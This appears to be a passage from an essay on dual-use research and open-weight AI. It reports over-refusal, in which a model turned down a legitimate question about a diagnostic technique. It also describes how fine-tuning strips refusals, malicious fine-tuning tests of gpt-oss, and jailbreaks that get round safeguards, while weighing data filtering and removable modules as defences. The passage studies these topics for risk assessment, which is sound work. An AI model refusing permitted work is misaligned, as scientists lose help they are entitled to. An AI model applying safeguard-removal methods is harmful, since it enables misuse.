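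Within two weeks, Bill Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil objected in *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005). They argued that the genome was in effect the design of a weapon, and that terrorists would find it easier to use than the design of an atomic bomb. They suggested publishing particular insights, such as what might explain the virus's virulence, but sharing the full genome only with scientists who gave "suitable security assurances". The Foresight Institute reported that they also wanted a new "Manhattan Project" for defences against viruses. Their position was milder than Joy's in 2000, when he had proposed giving up some kinds of research altogether.

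Nobody is publicly known to have used the 1918 flu genome in an attack, though perhaps only because few people with the skill wanted to. The virus is probably less dangerous than it was in 1918, because many people now have some immunity to related strains. In 2010 researchers found that the 2009 swine flu vaccine protected mice against the 1918 virus. But Kurzweil and Joy were right to worry that the release would be permanent, because the genome is still public and the tools for using it are now much better.

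### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections.

In December the NSABB recommended publishing the teams' conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Kurzweil and Joy had proposed something similar for the 1918 virus. The board thought the possible harm was large enough to justify an unusual restriction on science.

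Three months later it reversed its recommendation. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. It had several reasons:

- The revised papers made the viruses look less dangerous than members had feared. Fouchier's virus, for example, had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air.
- Members heard new evidence that knowing the specific genetic changes could help laboratories watch for them in nature.
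- Countries that supply virus samples expect to see the results, and secrecy could make them less willing to cooperate.
- Nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to the people who needed them. Export controls and freedom-of-information laws both got in the way.

The last reason would have applied however dangerous the papers were. Publishing only part of a paper requires a trusted way to share the rest, and nobody could set one up in three months. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

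Critics also doubted that the findings would improve surveillance. Many countries with infected poultry analysed few samples, often months after collecting them, so a list of warning signs would have been of little use to them. The value of the findings therefore depended on whether governments improved their monitoring.

Publication can also raise the risk of accidents by encouraging more laboratories to repeat dangerous work. A strain of flu that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, and most experts who have studied it suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Bostrom's argument that openness lets outsiders catch mistakes is more reassuring for a calculation, which people can check on paper, than for a result that people check by making a virus again.

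### Horsepox

In January 2018 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans published an account of how it made horsepox virus from manufactured DNA. Scientists believe horsepox is extinct in the wild. It is not a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it.

Evans hoped the virus would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine, and a company developing one helped pay for the work. He also thought governments needed proof that someone could recreate smallpox, so that they would not rely entirely on guarding the two laboratories that hold the official stocks.

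Critics replied that safer smallpox vaccines already existed, and that experts had expected such a synthesis to be possible since 2002, when another team made poliovirus. Defenders therefore learned little from the proof, while the published method might save an attacker some work. The critics had the better argument about the method. Evans had already reported the result to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2016, so governments could have acted on his warning without the paper. However, other scientists would have found the work harder to check without it, and withholding the toxin H sequence had the same drawback.

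The American rules on dangerous research did not apply, because horsepox was not on the list of 15 agents and toxins and the team worked in Canada. Two journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* then accepted it after a committee at the journal weighed the risks. The most favourable judgement decided the outcome, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

### The genome of January 2020

The strongest example in favour of openness is the publication of the genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January 2020, but the authorities had told them not to publish without permission. On 11 January the Australian virologist Edward Holmes posted the genome online with the agreement of Zhang Yongzhen, whose team in Shanghai had sequenced it. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for "rectification".

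Scientists elsewhere could start work without a sample of the virus. Within two days the WHO had published instructions for a test and the American company Moderna had settled on the design of its vaccine, but the rest of the work took much longer.

| Step | Date | Time since the genome appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna settles its vaccine design | 13 January 2020 | 2 days |
| First volunteer receives it | 16 March 2020 | 65 days |
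| Britain starts vaccinating the public with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 8 December 2020 | 332 days |
| Half of the world's people have had a full initial course | Around the end of 2021 | Nearly 2 years |

Countries had recorded more than 1.5 million COVID-19 deaths by the time vaccination began in Britain. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, including unrecorded deaths. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that the vaccines still prevented about 14 million COVID-19 deaths in their first year of use.

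Defenders were also quick because of earlier open research. Scientists had spent years publishing work on related coronaviruses, so the vaccine designers knew which part of the virus to target. For a less familiar virus, designing a vaccine could have taken much longer than two days.

The virus was already spreading, so publishing its sequence gave would-be attackers little they could not get from the outbreak, and it helped doctors and vaccine developers a lot. In Swire's terms, the sequence belonged in the "open source" category. But this case does not show that biologists should publish every genome. The 1918 virus, the altered bird flu and horsepox were not circulating, so publication could give attackers something new, and defenders had no outbreak to fight yet.

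### How much do AI models help novices?

Language models add a new concern, because they can explain published methods to people who could not follow the papers. The largest public laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found little effect. Its 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked without an instructor on safe tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety filters. The others had internet access but no AI.

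Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it 2.6-fold. The team had chosen the size of the trial expecting success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. But both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

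The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to set up. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work with other people or already have some training. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what a small group with one competent biologist could do.

Tests on computers have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. This may overstate the novices' advantage over experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was small, with 10 people taking the written tests and another 47 working on programming tasks. About nine in ten participants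 said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The two studies' results may differ because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, or because the models of 2025 gave bad advice. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also took part in the computer study, re-examined the laboratory trial with RAND, using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as having got this step right. The new analysis found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and that the models had often given wrong advice.

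Twelve people then succeeded at the practical work, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29 who had a correct plan. Lack of manual skill therefore explains less of the failure than it first seemed. The higher figure probably overstates how well the others would have done with a correct plan, because people who plan carefully may also be better at practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Since the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, those available to download today are probably more helpful than the models in the trial.

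More help for novices would not raise the risk of an outbreak proportionally, because most novices have no wish to cause one and those who do face other obstacles. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold effect. These predictions are only judgements, and forecasters had expected far more people to complete the 2025 trial than did.

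The trials are also slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, the results appeared in February 2026, and the re-examination followed in November. By then, developers had released several newer generations of models. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people unprotected. A company that wants to release a model next month cannot run an eight-week trial first, so it has to rely on faster tests that may not predict what people can do in a laboratory.

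### Leaving viruses out of open biological models

Some AI models are trained on genetic sequences rather than text. Scientists use them to study disease or design proteins, and developers often publish the weights. Evo 2, one of the largest, was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers published the weights, code and training data, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. But they left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data.

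The exclusion had the intended effect. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses. The model was still useful for other work, such as predicting whether a change in a human gene is likely to cause disease. Leaving out one part of the data therefore let the developers be open about nearly everything.

The same family of models has helped scientists design working bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat infections. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (2026) argues that the results were less novel than the headlines suggested, because the designers had trained the model further on many close relatives of the virus they wanted. Eukaryote would still like such work to stop before it goes further.

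Excluding training data is voluntary, and developers judge the risk differently. *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, was trained with that data included. Its developers considered the danger low, partly because only 0.2 per cent of the training viruses infect people. They may well be right about this model, but they were judging their own work.

Developers sometimes cite filtering pretraining data as a reason they can safely publish weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's tests partly support this claim. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that leaving out viral data weakened models mainly in the areas developers intended, but that further training on such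 data could restore the lost ability.

Testing only the published model can therefore make it seem safer than it is. *The time window before biological AI spreads* recommends that people assessing a model before its release consider what it might do with additional data. The protection also depends partly on who can get that data.

### Restricting a small class of data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling some of that data at the source. It sorts biological data into five levels. The lowest level covers the vast majority of the data and has no restrictions. The levels above it cover data on viruses, and the controls get stricter as the data become more useful for predicting or designing a dangerous virus. The highest level is for data on changes that would make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous.

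For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would send their programs to a secure computer system, as British researchers do with patient records. This would give biology a way to restrict access to approved scientists, which the NSABB lacked in 2012. However, most such systems have far too little computing power to train a large AI model.

The proposal covers only new data, so it would not withdraw the 1918 genome or anything else already public. It would also achieve less if models learned to infer dangerous properties from ordinary data. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect biological AI to keep needing large datasets, because scientists do not know the underlying rules well enough to program them directly. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models can predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone.

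They would normally place new genomes of viruses that infect people in the lowest restricted level, but would lift the restrictions for a virus that is causing a significant outbreak. It is hard to decide when an outbreak counts as significant. On 11 January 2020, China had reported 41 cases of COVID-19 and one death, and an official committee might have wanted to wait for more evidence. Scientists should therefore be able to publish the genome of a newly discovered outbreak virus without waiting for a committee to declare an emergency.

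Other proposals restrict the tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) presents the data levels and NTI's tiers for biological AI tools as complementary, since the levels control what goes into a model and the tiers control who can use it. For chatbots, *BioTIER* (2026) identifies a set of very high-risk topics, a "minute proportion" of biomedical knowledge, that models should refuse to discuss with ordinary users. It also defines a much larger set of harmless topics that models should answer questions about, including some that sound alarming.

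The second set matters because current safeguards often block ordinary work. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a technique for preparing patient samples for diagnosis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Every other model answered, and an expert scored the best answers from two open-weight models higher than the older Opus 5's answer. This was one question with one judge, but it shows how badly drawn limits can push legitimate scientists towards models with weaker safeguards or none.

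### Does biology favour the attacker?

In the statement that Anthropic published, Amodei calls a biological defence a "multi-year operational task in the best case". His evidence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid companies to test and manufacture COVID-19 vaccines at the same time.

The record mostly supports him on vaccines. The first public doses came after 11 months, faster than "multi-year", but protecting half the world took almost two years. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even if they met it, they would still have to make and deliver the doses.

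The evidence that AI could make an attack quick is weaker. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s but is not known to have killed anyone with them. Hong and colleagues did not find that 2025 models removed such difficulties for novices. Better models might remove them, especially for people with some training, but neither trial tested that.

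A vaccine is only one kind of defence. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous organism, which could stop an attack before it begins. AI might help people disguise an order, but screening software can improve too. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that four updated programs worked well in tests against AI-altered sequences, but calls for new approaches as AI advances. Screening also can't stop orders placed with companies that don't use it.

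Clean air would help after an attack had begun, and against natural outbreaks too. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can remove or disable airborne germs even when nobody knows which germ is present. In a hospital in Peru, Rod Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a ward for tuberculosis patients to groups of guinea pigs. With ultraviolet lamps on in the ward, 9.5 per cent of the animals became infected, compared with 35 per cent when the lamps were off. The effect on a pandemic would probably be smaller, because a disease such as flu differs from tuberculosis and people also infect each other at home.

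Amodei is therefore probably right that attackers would have the advantage once a new and highly contagious virus was spreading, because even a very fast vaccine would arrive after many people had died. But this doesn't show that attackers have the advantage in biology generally, since they can fail at many points before a virus spreads. Fitting schools, hospitals and offices with systems that clean the air would also take years, but governments can start before an outbreak, and engineers can publish everything they learn about these systems without helping anyone make a virus.

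## Whether safeguards survive the release of model weights

A language model learns most of what it knows, including anything its training text contained about viruses or hacking, in a first stage of training on trillions of words. Developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests afterward, in a much shorter second stage. That stage mostly changes how the model responds and leaves the knowledge in place, so someone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little more training.

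Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to undo, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best methods that outside testers have checked withstand only a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the weights. Harmless training, such as adapting a model to a company's own documents, can also weaken refusals. Many users don't need to do any training, because thousands of "uncensored" versions of open models are already on Hugging Face, as Özcan and colleagues point out.

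In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested models of 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters with and without their safeguards. The difference in dangerous ability between the two versions grew with the size of the model.

A company that hosts a model can also filter requests and replies, watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw a bad version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the old version. It could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss in this way, which was downloaded more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can switch them off.

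### Training gpt-oss for misuse

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They called their method malicious fine-tuning.

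The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, on specialist material and with web browsing practice, and another for hacking, on 264 security puzzles.

The main closed model used for comparison was o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. The two scored about the same on average across four outside tests from SecureBio. The hacking version barely improved on the original and stayed below o3. Without hints, none of the models completed any simulated network attack.

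Wallace and colleagues also tested three rival open models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The biology version of gpt-oss was generally better than all three. But on most of the biology tests, at least one rival matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser. They had not trained the rivals for misuse, so an attacker could probably have got better results from those models too.

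OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after this training. OpenAI inferred that a release would add little to the existing risk, and published the weights. That inference was reasonable, but it depended on the model being too weak to be very dangerous, not on its refusals, which the team had deliberately removed. The model may also have been close to the High level, because OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as High in biology a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued.

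### Leaving the knowledge out

A more durable approach is to keep hazardous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two telltale biological terms, about 8 per cent of the total. A gentler version passed some of these documents to a second program that checked whether they were hazardous. Running that program took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

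The team then tried to restore the hazardous knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore that knowledge either, although it quickly undid safeguards that the team had added to other models after training. The filtered models showed no loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

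Filtering seemed to achieve little for gpt-oss, perhaps because it was milder. OpenAI removed some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model's biology scores were still about what its general ability would predict. If a fact appears many times in the training data, halving the number of appearances probably won't prevent the model from learning it.

Even a model that never learned a fact can use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, and the filtered models did well. An extra safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, at first stopped the models from using the passages, but it failed when the team both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

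How much this weakness matters depends on who finds the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model. But human experts search better than novices, and models that know a subject may likewise search better than models that don't. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. A model could also explain a paper to a novice who would not understand it alone.

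The 10,000 steps are less reassuring than they sound, because each training attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. Finding good training data may be harder for an attacker. The dataset used in the attack, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on something similar. That would stop many individuals but not a government. As with uncensored models, one person who succeeded could share the modified model with everyone.

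The models were also small, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original version of the main test, so the team removed questions that models could guess. Filtering seems to work better on precise knowledge than on behaviour such as producing abusive text. It may work poorly for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

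### Modules that a developer can remove

A developer that filters hazardous knowledge out of its training data withholds that knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers, unless it pays to train a second model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this tradeoff in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The team came from Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio, with one independent researcher.

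In one experiment, researchers added small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. Training on virology papers always updated the virology module but updated the shared core only about half the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collected in the module. During ordinary training, the researchers sometimes switched on a random module so that the core would work with or without one. Deleting the virology module afterwards removed much of the model's ability in virology and left its other abilities largely intact.

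In the main experiment, the sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language that stood in for private code. One modular model performed about as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth of the computing power to train. The method did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. In that test, the modular model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60 per cent of the way through its training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through, because unlabelled hazardous text got through the filter.

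A company could use this method to host the complete model for approved virologists and publish the weights without the virology module. Roland and colleagues suggest such releases, but their evidence does not yet support one for a leading model. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not what people could do with them. They also tried to restore the missing knowledge with only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect that even filtered models would recover some of that knowledge if trained on much more data.

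### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems that researchers would have to solve to manage the risks of open-weight models well.

| Stage | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter across languages, media and model sizes; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
| Training methods | How to remove knowledge so that it stays removed; how to plant false beliefs about hazardous procedures without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information that someone supplies |
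| Testing | How to set common standards; which modifications to try; how to find the strongest attacks and defences without trying them all; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | Whether users could reconstruct the private part of a model split between their computers and the developer's; how to make split models fast and cheap; whether tying models to particular hardware or encrypting them is practical |
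| Tracing | How to mark models so that the mark survives changes; how to tell which models descend from which; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

They don't expect any of this work to produce an unbreakable safeguard. People can undo any safeguard with enough further training on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make removal "sufficiently onerous".

### What GLM-5.2 refused

In June 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded it and tested its safeguards. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used published methods of bypassing refusals. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw. It also answered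 sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

The non-profit SaferAI got a worse result. GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*). The wording of the tasks may explain the difference from CAISI's result, since GLM-5.2 seems to refuse mainly when a request sounds malicious. A stricter model would block more legitimate work, as Hugging Face found with closed models during its own emergency.

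Both evaluations measured only what people could get by asking, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The model's abilities therefore matter more than its refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 completed about a third of the 32 steps before stalling. The exercise had no active defenders, so a real network would be harder to break into. Still, OpenAI's main reason for releasing gpt-oss was that even a retrained version was not very dangerous, and that is becoming harder to say of the strongest open models.

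### Are removable safeguards useless?

Safeguards can be worth including in a model even if anyone can remove them, because most people who might misuse the model will not retrain it. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so a casual user will probably use them through a hosting company, which can keep the refusals and add its own filters. Refusals can also stop an impulsive request from someone who would not look for an uncensored version.

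The deterrent is weaker for small models that run on a laptop, because people can easily download a modified copy. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Nobody has measured how much misuse removable safeguards prevent overall, so Commey had to assume a figure.

Developers should still include safeguards, since they take few resources to add and probably prevent some harm. But they are a poor defence against catastrophe. If a few determined people could use a model to kill millions, discouraging everyone else would barely reduce the danger. The controls on GLM-5.3 have the same limit. Z.AI trained the model to be good at security work and spent two weeks strengthening its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes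 Cybersecurity Gains* calls these guardrails temporary, in contrast to OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the companies' most capable hacking models.

Closed models are misused too. Wallace and colleagues cite reports of attackers using AI services to write phishing messages and malicious code. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks" in closed models from xAI and Google. These are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards on many subjects. Some researchers have also removed safeguards through the retraining services that closed developers sell. A closed developer can fix these problems, but only after someone notices them. OpenAI allowed for such misuse in its biology tests by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

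### What test result would justify a release?

Before releasing a model with dangerous abilities, the developer should have to show that a serious attempt at misuse failed, not just that the model has a high refusal rate. The testers would need more money, skill and time than the attackers they are worried about, and they should be free to retrain the model and give it documents and tools. The result would justify release if the testers still could not get substantially more help from the model than those attackers can already get elsewhere.

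Developers also have to say which attackers their tests assume. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing the attackers' technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before the tests begin. As with preregistration, the developer could not then choose a weaker attacker after seeing the results.

Even a good test leaves doubt about whether a model is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that it is safe". Suppose testers make 100 independent attempts at an attack and all of them fail. The true chance of success could still be 3 per cent per attempt, since that would produce 100 failures about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an attacker who tried 50 times would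 have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With a hacking model, some attackers can retry easily and in private, for example by searching public code for flaws.

A model that can give dangerous help unavailable elsewhere fails this standard, however well it refuses. The developer would then need evidence about society's defences. For a hacking model, the developer could show that maintainers had already fixed most of the serious flaws the model can find. In 2026, open-source software received about 0.4 patches a year for each flaw waiting to be fixed, and at that rate the average wait would be two and a half years. For a model that could help someone make a new pandemic virus, the developer would have to show that countries could stop an outbreak before it killed many people, which no country can do yet.

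## How long secrecy delays others

Withholding a dangerous model protects people only until someone else steals it, copies it or builds an equivalent. That delay is hard to measure for AI, because rivals and thieves hide what they have. It is better documented for the atomic bomb, because historians have studied records from the countries that kept the secret and from the Soviet Union, which built a bomb anyway.

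### Szilard's campaign for silence

In January 1939 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, published evidence that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. Physicists soon called this fission. Leo Szilard, then in New York, wanted to know whether each split released new neutrons. If enough were released, they could split more atoms and start the chain reaction he had imagined in 1933. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was likely to look for the neutrons too, and raised the possibility of withholding the results.

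Joliot-Curie's team reported in *Nature* in March that fission did release neutrons. Two groups at Columbia University, one with Szilard and one with Enrico Fermi, had found the same thing at about the same time but asked *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard's allies then proposed that journals delay printing papers but record their dates, so that nobody lost credit. Joliot-Curie replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. He also believed in open science, and his team wanted to be first. The Columbia papers appeared in April.

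Later that month the Paris team estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is nearer 2.5, but the estimate made a chain reaction look likely. Within days two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about a possible uranium explosive, and a physicist in London alerted British officials. So publication did prompt governments to act. But three groups had made the discovery within weeks of each other, and Germans had discovered fission itself, so Joliot-Curie's silence would probably have delayed Germany by months at most.

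In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on fission, and it held back those with military value. One unpublished result, the finding by Columbia scientists that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, may have mattered a good deal. In early 1941 a German measurement spoiled by impurities suggested that graphite would not work, and the German programme came to depend on heavy water, a scarce material from a plant in Norway. Historians dispute how much the error set the programme back, since the German army also thought pure graphite too expensive. Still, a result that others are likely to get wrong is a better candidate for secrecy than one that several groups find at about the same time.

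The lack of publications also hinted at the secret work. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and *Physical Review* published a short report of the finding. Early in 1942 he looked in a university library for foreign scientists' responses. He found none and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. His letter may not have changed much, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

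### Spies and uranium

The most damaging spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked for the British and began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941. He joined Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb, in 1944. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. Its scientists already had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but Lavrenty Beria, who ran the project for Stalin, wanted one that was known to work.

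Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project vary. David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies a saving of two or three years. Others estimate one or two years, and a US congressional committee said in 1951 that the saving was at least 18 months. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of American nuclear secrecy, is among those who suspect it was smaller, because the uranium supply limited how fast the project could move.

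The timing suggests that uranium was a major cause of the delay. The Soviet Union had a good description of a working bomb by the middle of 1945 but needed four more years to build one. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, spent more than 80 per cent of its roughly $1.9 billion on the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. Spies could pass on the design work, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium.

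In 1945 Soviet troops found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, reportedly said that this saved a year. If so, the uranium may have sped up the project nearly as much as the spying did.

Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's rich uranium ore and thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build an atomic bomb. Several scientists advising the US government expected it to take three to five. The shortage of rich ore was a real obstacle, but the Soviet Union overcame it much sooner than Groves expected because he had underestimated how much labour the state would put into mining poor ore.

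Computing power is AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium. The need for it slows anyone who has to train a leading model from scratch, which is why the United States restricts chip exports. But a thief who takes the finished weights doesn't have to train the model. Kimi K3, the Chinese model behind the dispute of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it is compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, it takes up 1.4 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need expensive processors to run it, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

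### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It matched two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the closed models that performed most like them, and counted the months between release dates. The open models trailed by four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

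The first set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, and the hardest eight would normally require someone with more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

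The lag was longer in a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model released seven months before it. The institute treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It also did little to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

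Open models can also make an ability much cheaper to use. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though each would be less likely to get far.

For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other organisations' data to put the lag between closed and open models at four to eight months, and says it has narrowed over two years. All these figures compare release dates. A closed developer may have had its model for months before releasing it, so the time between an ability first appearing and reaching an open model is longer than the published lag.

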